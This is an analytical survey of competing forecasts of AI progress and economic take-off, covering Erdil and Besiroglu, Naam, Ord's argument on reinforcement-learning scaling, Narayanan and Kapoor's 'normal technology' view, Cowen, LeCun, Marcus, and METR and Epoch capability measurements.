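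Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. But they acknowledge that investors may be considering factors the model leaves out, such as future regulation, taxes or the cost of robots. Because the model's prediction is so far from actual investment, it is weak evidence for any particular growth rate.

This is partly why Potlogea and Ho are only moderately confident. GATE leaves out robotics, delays while firms adopt new technology, and market power, and including them could make growth slower. It also leaves out general improvements in productivity and a rapid take-off driven by software, which could make growth faster. If the modellers added obstacles until the results looked reasonable, they would be choosing the answer themselves. Potlogea and Ho conclude that being nearly certain either way is a mistake. GATE also isn't independent support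 for Erdil and Besiroglu, since its growth comes from the same assumption that investment can buy labour.

### The case for multi-decade timelines

None of this shows when AI will be able to do most work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 percent chance that it would take ten years or less. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

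Erdil began by estimating that remote work worldwide would be worth about $20 trillion a year, then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. If it kept growing at its long-run percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent with each doubling. His precedent is internet companies, whose revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s but, after allowing for inflation, had doubled at most twice more since 2000.

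He reached a similar date by projecting the growth of computing power. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about 1/2,500 of the computing power of all human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. But this depends on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power as the second growth argument. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by about eight years.

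Erdil doubts that software could bring the date forward much, for three reasons. A researcher's job is messier than the tasks in coding tests, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Real-world data and computing power for experiments would also run short if only the number of AI researchers grew. Finally, many of the best algorithms work only at large scale, so companies might not discover or benefit from them without more chips.

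He says these arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10 percent chance that, within the decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without the stock of computing power more than doubling.

Erdil appears not to have published a new median since. A month later, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) still thought that AI models only assisted engineers and were far from replacing them. Other forecasters have moved closer to the software view. In FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks forecasts by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

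Some of the evidence Erdil relied on has also changed. In April 2025 he told Patel that no reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. That argument is harder to make after the burst of AI results in October 2026, although proving new results is not quite the same as inventing new concepts. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in early 2026 than his middle path allows, but his forecast was for the whole industry over many years. Besiroglu had said that $500 billion of revenue at OpenAI would change his mind considerably, but $100 billion would not.

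Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, have also discussed a faster scenario, in which the economy is growing 10 percent a year by 2035. They expect people to adopt AI quickly and think the main delays will come from training models and building infrastructure.

### The reply from the software side

People who expect a software-driven take-off reply that Erdil counts AI workers as if they were ordinary human workers. A company can already pay extra to run an AI model many times faster. It could use its fastest and smartest models for AI research first, long before there were enough chips to automate all office work. If that improved the models quickly, AI might be far more capable than people by the time it automated the rest of the economy.

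They support this with a thought experiment. If everyone working in AI research thought fifty times more slowly, and none of them was cleverer than today's median person, AI would surely improve much more slowly, even with the same chips. By the same reasoning, faster and more able researchers should make AI improve much more quickly.

Erdil's side can answer that losing researchers could slow AI progress a lot even if adding more would speed it up only a little. A kitchen with one oven suffers if it loses most of its cooks, but gains little from fifty more. AI research may similarly be limited more by computing power than by researchers. The software side then asks why today's mix of researchers and chips would happen to be so close to the point where extra thinking stops helping. Neither side has the experiment that would settle this, in which a company's computing power is held fixed while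 the quantity and quality of its research labour greatly increase.

The case for a software-driven take-off grew somewhat stronger in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30. But the paper describes progress on software tasks that are easy to check, and Erdil's doubts are about the rest of a researcher's job.

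Erdil told Patel that growth could become self-sustaining in an economy much smaller than the world's, though probably larger than a single city of robot factories in the desert. He expects AI to spread widely anyway, because each new use supplies data that the next models can learn from.

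## The case for fast progress without a runaway

Some people expect AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology and to do more and more of the work of building its successors, but they don't expect each improvement to bring the next one sooner. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion), the economics blogger Noah Smith points out that AI took about three years to go from failing at simple addition to solving a problem that no mathematician had solved, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He thinks that at the present steady rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

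### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam set out a detailed version of this case in September 2026. He grants that AI already makes researchers and engineers at the AI companies more productive, and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He had seen no clear evidence of anything much more autonomous, though the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. He disagrees with the take-off forecasters about what would happen then, because he thinks each improvement would still be harder than the last, even in a fully automated laboratory.

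Extra training and extra thinking time both keep making models better, but each additional unit of computing power helps less, so a company has to keep adding resources just to maintain its pace. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam's follow-up from October, cites as evidence Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current rate of progress. If so, part of AI's help goes into offsetting the rising difficulty, and only the remainder can make progress faster. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a similar loop, in which models become central to AI development but every added batch of agents and chips brings more repetition and waste.

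Naam also uses figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This gap may exaggerate how much of the extra AI use was wasted. A shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however useful the AI was, and researchers may also learn more from each experiment if AI helps them design it.

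AI excels at chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check almost every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman at some of this work and will soon be superhuman at more of it. In late November, after Naam wrote, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

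Naam doubts that this ability carries over to open-ended research. Even the best models need far more training data than people do, learn poorly from continuing experience and fail at tasks that people find easy. His main evidence is OpenAI's records of its own research. The company's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 percent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the rest of the period. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours.

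An AI that ran a research programme by itself would have to string together many such tasks, some of which take people weeks or months. Anthropic's figures suggest this is still some way off, since Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the company's research tasks but completed none entirely alone. Naam admits OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures also end before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September.

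Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is much closer to mathematics than this suggests. In remarks quoted by Noahpinion, he says both fields reward persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and both let AI practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. His argument is persuasive for the large part of AI research that involves improving a known metric. It is less so for choosing which metric to work on, where, in Anthropic's tests, Claude seldom improved on a researcher's good decisions.

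Naam concludes that the feedback loop is real but, on his estimate, five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He thinks a runaway would probably take a major conceptual breakthrough, or several. But he writes that forecasters "have repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he "could well be next". He also wants much better data and says his conclusion should change as the measurements do.

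### A one-time gain from reasoning

Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. Since 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on two methods that they had barely used before in language models. In reinforcement learning, or RL, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led it to the right ones. In inference scaling, the model reasons for longer before it answers, which uses more computing power. Companies could at first multiply the computing power they used for both methods many times over because they started from so little. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once these methods take up much of their total computing power.

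*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares the gains from more reinforcement learning (RL) with the gains from letting a model think for longer, using OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning models' scores on a mathematics competition. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same improvement from RL would have required about 10,000 times as much RL training, so a tenfold increase in RL was worth about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

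This was still a good use of computing power while RL was a tiny fraction of the total. In the table, the computing power for pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict text, is fixed at 1.

| Computing power for RL | Total for training | Effect of the next tenfold increase in RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times as much |
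| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times as much |

On Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings roughly the same gain, but the first adds only 9 percent to the cost of training, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. He estimated that companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. Another millionfold increase would make training roughly a million times as expensive. Elon Musk's xAI appeared to be using as much compute for RL as for pre-training by July 2025, and Ord thought its main rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases in RL became expensive.

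Longer reasoning could keep helping, but companies pay for it every time someone uses the model. In one comparison, the reasoning model produced chains of thought about 30 times as long as its predecessor could use productively. Ord describes this as giving a model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent.

A one-time gain remains after the growth that produced it ends. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete normally doubles every seven months, but doubles every three and a half months for two years while companies scale up RL. At the end of that period, AI would be two years ahead of the old trend. If the old doubling time then returned, AI would stay two years ahead, but forecasts that extended the faster trend would become less accurate every month.

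Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much this matters. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so reasoning that is expensive today may soon be cheap. The article also says there is little data on RL. That is a fair criticism, since Ord's main training curves come from one company and from versions of one mathematics test. AI companies keep most of this information secret, which is why the data is so limited.

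Ord predicts a slowdown rather than an imminent stop. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, though not necessarily much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Growth in computing power might then matter about half as much to AI progress as before, unless someone found a new way to use it. He added that RL mainly improves skills with checkable answers, so test scores now overstate progress on everything else. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* likewise found that great efforts to make RL work beyond such tasks had so far achieved little.

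The data from late 2026 show no slowdown. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion in the spring that Mythos Preview might be ahead of trend because of one unusually large training run. It counts less against Ord, since a company can give RL a larger share of its computing power without making the total grow any faster. But METR also guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, in which case RL could account for only a small part.

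That guess is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, where RL works best. None of this can refute a forecast about 2027, but Ord expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026, and at Anthropic it seems to have been about twice as fast.

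Companies may also have found something new to scale, the number of agents working together. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to cooperate, and in September it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that using more agents may be another way to turn computing power into better performance. Naam replies that large numbers of agents mostly help with speed. In the clearest experiments he found, each time the number of agents was multiplied, results on hard problems improved by the same small amount at best, and often by less, though he concedes that there are few such experiments. Even if Naam is right about agents, companies could avoid Ord's slowdown through a series of one-time gains, provided that they found each new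 one before the last ran out.

### Karpathy's view

Sceptics of a near-term take-off often cite Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led work on Tesla's Autopilot. In October 2025 he thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was another decade away (Twyman, *Daily AI Report from D.C.*). He said on Patel's podcast that the models were amazing but still needed a lot of work, and that the industry was overselling what was really "slop". For most of his own programming, he preferred AI that completed the code he was typing (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*).

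His tone changed within about two months. After trying newer coding agents, he wrote in December that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and could perhaps be ten times as powerful if he learned to use them properly. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where he was to set up a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*. By October he said the most advanced AI could finish in weeks work that might take highly experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that most professionals still see "only a modest uplift", while a few experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

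Karpathy doesn't seem to have given a new date for general AI. But he based his ten-year estimate on the limitations of earlier models, and he has since seen those limitations shrink, so the estimate is not a reliable guide to his present view.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The obvious objection is that people who predict slower progress keep being wrong. Twyman also recounts how the podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded that AI was in a slump and later admitted his mistake. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI was probably speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2. By November, the AI Futures Project put the figure for Anthropic at 1.7. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that many of the forecasters who moved their dates forward that month were only making a change they should have made earlier.

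Naam accepts the record but still thinks forecasters should work with what they can measure. He also points to *AI 2027*, whose forecast may have been too fast. It implied that by July 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on coding tasks that take about 11 hours, roughly 44 times as long as the research tasks in OpenAI's records. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but it makes him wary of claims that the scenario is on track.

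Many of the biggest surprises have also come in mathematics and coding, where superhuman AI is consistent with Naam's argument. A forecaster who expected AI to take far longer to solve a famous problem can still be right that automated research won't run away. The record is stronger evidence against confident predictions that AI will take a decade to learn some skill, especially one needed for research.

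People who doubt a runaway can still take the possibility seriously. In late November, Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more capable than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that they did not consider this a huge difference.

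## The case for slow transformation

People who expect AI to change the world slowly have two different reasons. Some think that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations have to change first. Others think that today's methods cannot produce AI with general human-level ability, so someone will have to invent something new first. A person can hold either view without the other. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who expects a slow take-off, says his view is not based on pessimism about the models.

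### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages between a better AI method and a changed economy. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same name.

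| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Poor reliability, and the cost of learning from mistakes |
| Early adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn new habits |
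| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Regulation, and the need for many people to agree |

Games and driving illustrate the difference between a method and an application. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But the loop took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game and safety concerns limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

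Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving more than chess. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Some questions, such as whether a drug is safe or an economic policy works, require experiments on people, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale those up quickly.

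Their main historical example is electrification. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because installing electric power in an old factory did not make it much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, which took a lot of experimenting in many industries.

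They also doubt that AI will become able to do all valuable work at a single moment. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks therefore keeps changing as AI improves.

The two still expect slow diffusion, but they now pay much more attention to what happens inside AI companies. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement. They thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived.

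In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They also criticise sceptics who name a bottleneck without asking whether it could be eased. If clinical trials would delay AI's new drugs for years, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations or reformed regulators could make testing faster. On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, they announced STABL, a research organisation that will first look at how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

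### Slow sectors and restrictive rules

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) considers which parts of the economy AI would have to speed up. He begins with the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet can't raise its productivity by playing faster, but its members' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Over time, sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of the economy.

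In America, the government runs or subsidises many of these sectors, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. If AI makes everything else cheaper, the slow sectors will become an even larger share of the economy and hold down measured growth.

Cowen also thinks human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the supply of new drugs would depend on how quickly the regulator approved them. People can also limit what a team produces. In what economists call the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the worst performer determines the productivity of the whole group. Once AI is good enough, the worst performers are the people, and improving the AI further does little for the group's productivity.

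Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. A keynote description quoted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) gives a similar figure, with growth rising from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. Cowen says compounding would make the world "very different a few decades out", but after 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5 percent a year would be only about 16 percent larger than one growing at 2 percent.

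He chose so low a number partly because North American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent, despite four centuries of new technology. He admits that he can't fully explain this pattern. It is a good reason to be wary of extreme forecasts, but weak support for forecasting half a point rather than, say, two.

The economist Eli Dourado made a related argument in 2023 about four large industries. He thinks land-use rules are the main obstacle to building more homes in America, and that regulation also holds back energy and transport projects. In health, AI could help most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market. But the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and Dourado blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

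Dourado thinks computers, the internet and smartphones did so little for productivity because they left these obstacles in place. He expects AI to transform the media, but that industry makes up only about 2 percent of world output. He admits that as a teenager he watched a demonstration of online video at about one frame per second and wrongly decided it would never work. But he says he would have been right to predict that online video would not contribute much to economic growth.

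Erdil and Besiroglu would reply that the gains from AI would be too large for governments to keep such rules in place. Housing gives reason to doubt this. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls a Silicon Valley figure pointing to a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. In 2026, Mounk says, California's housing crisis is as bad as ever. The state is home to most of the leading AI companies, and high prices have given it a reason to build for decades.

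### Could AI avoid the bottlenecks?

One reply is that AI spreads through software people already have. Electricity needed wires and new factories, whereas a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model the day it is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a technology without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. AI as Normal Technology concedes that instant release probably makes diffusion slightly faster.

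"Slightly" seems too low for some kinds of work. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in just over a year. Adoption was unusually easy there because the staff build the tool, can test the code immediately and don't need a regulator's permission to use it. But much AI research has the same advantages, and that is where a software-driven take-off would begin.

AI workers might also bypass slow organisations. A university's Faculty Senate can refuse to adopt AI, but it can't stop a new competitor from teaching students with an almost entirely AI staff. The O-ring model would matter less to such a competitor, because it would have few people to hold the AI back. Cowen himself makes an exception for specialised calculations in which AI doesn't have to work with people.

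This reply is a better answer to Cowen's point about teams than to Dourado's point about rules. A new firm can escape old habits and office politics, but it still needs permission to sell a drug or build a power line.

None of these arguments shows that a take-off inside an AI company is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor say theirs would apply even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". A company could therefore develop far more capable AI while hospitals, house building and economic growth changed little. Slow diffusion could even make the eventual change feel more sudden, because people outside the company would see few effects from the earlier systems.

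Slow diffusion also gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of the slow effects on jobs but not their views on safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson thought that AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen society's defences and consider restrictions on AI companies costly and easy to get around.

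The deepest disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could get around the bottlenecks. People who expect a take-off think it could get around most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI's power depends on things outside it, such as data, equipment and people's consent, which more intelligence does not automatically provide. The history of electricity can't settle this, because a superintelligence, unlike electricity, might be able to work out how to speed up its own adoption.

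### Whether current methods are enough

The other case for a slow transformation is about what AI will be able to do. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, wrote in 2023 that large language models were "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes of visual data per second:

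16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10^14 bytes

LeCun says a young child has taken in about as much data through sight as developers used to train the largest language models on text, yet the child has learned how objects move and what happens when they fall. He wants AI to learn in a similar way, by building an internal model of the world and using it to predict the results of actions. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and a byte of video may contain less useful information than a byte of text. Developers also now train many models on images and video.

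LeCun also argued that mistakes build up as a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct.

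In a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, like those in ordinary computer programs.

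Later results count against several of their specific claims. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Models were soon answering such questions correctly. His argument about accumulating errors has not held up well either. Models can notice mistakes and go back, so the errors are neither independent nor irreversible. Reasoning models also tend to score higher when they think for longer, whereas LeCun's formula implies that longer answers should do worse.

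Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. That June he named five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI has since become very good at formal mathematics, as even Naam accepts, so that prediction looks doubtful. But success on some problems doesn't show that AI can convert any proof it is given.

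Another of the five tests was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining together existing libraries. In May 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied public code. They still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. A third test, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, needs a robot as well as a model.

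Marcus can reply that the systems that beat his expectations are partly the hybrids he recommended, because they run ordinary programs and use proof checkers, which work by explicit rules. This is a reasonable defence of his scientific view, but it does not support predicting a long delay. If companies can add the missing parts to existing models, whether a pure neural network could have managed alone makes little difference to the date of a take-off.

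A take-off through AI research also doesn't require AI that can do everything a person can. An AI that understood the physical world poorly might still discover better ways of training AI, perhaps including the methods LeCun thinks are missing. A limitation would prevent a take-off only if it affected the research itself.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that people learn constantly, but a language model largely stops learning when its training ends. After that, an agent depends mainly on what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Lee gave ChatGPT part of an essay he had never published. It identified him as the author but could not point to any specific evidence in the text. It had picked up a feel for his style during training and could not have learned a new writer's style nearly as well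 afterwards.

Lee says that scientists develop the same kind of unspoken knowledge from their experiments, and that today's AI agents have no reliable way to do so. For this reason, he expects self-improving AI to take a while, though he doesn't rule it out. Companies can partly make up for this by training their models further on the results of earlier work. Nobody has shown publicly whether that can replace learning during a project.

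Two recent experiments suggest that open-ended research is still difficult for AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

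The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. Neither changed its approach fundamentally after the first day. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But reviewer bias can't explain why both agents gave up with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

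Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gains, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison was demanding, because Owen and Bye chose a human idea that was already known to work, and most human ideas don't. It also covered only one technique. Still, a laboratory that relied on AI to choose its research would regularly need ideas of about that quality.

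## How fast capabilities are improving and whether tests reflect real work

Most forecasts of a take-off extend trends in test results, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether the tests resemble AI research. AI has improved quickly on tests for years, and faster since 2024. AI companies have only recently begun to publish how often their agents succeed at everyday research tasks, and those results are much less impressive.

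### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take anywhere from a second to many hours. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In effect, the curve assumes that

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They equal 1 when t = h, and a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4.

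The horizon at 80 percent success can be far shorter than at 50 percent. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope b of about 0.58, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve reaches 95 percent success at tasks of about two minutes. Nobody has measured the two-minute figure, and a few faulty test tasks could distort it. But a 50 percent horizon of several hours clearly doesn't mean that people can leave the AI alone for that long.

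In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus therefore objects that METR's best-known chart does not measure reliability. He is right about the 50 percent version, though a tool that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot and do little harm.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's rounded 50 percent horizons for several leading models.

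| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the 80 percent time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.2 months.

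The latest values are hard to use because the tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. On the rounded figures in the table, the horizon doubled every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be about eight months if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any measurement above that unreliable.

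Marcus points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent success, where Mythos Preview's horizon was only three or four hours. That makes the 80 percent series more useful for now. But METR estimates the 50 and 80 percent horizons from the same fitted curve, so a shortage of long tasks makes both less certain.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticises the human task times, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This matters more for the length of the horizons than for their growth. If the people METR timed were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

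### Broader measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. On its arbitrary scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier, scores 130. Epoch estimates progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on this version than on the original.

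Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This is close to the UK institute's figure, but the two are not fully independent because both rely on METR's results.

A steady gain of 14 points a year is fast, but it is not an acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch tested eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve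 predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated both steps.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a speed-up.

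A pair of straight lines describes a step up followed by steady progress at a faster pace, not progress that keeps accelerating. Reasoning models could produce that pattern without AI doing any AI research, and Ord's one-time gain would look the same until it ran out. But several continuously accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't rule them out.

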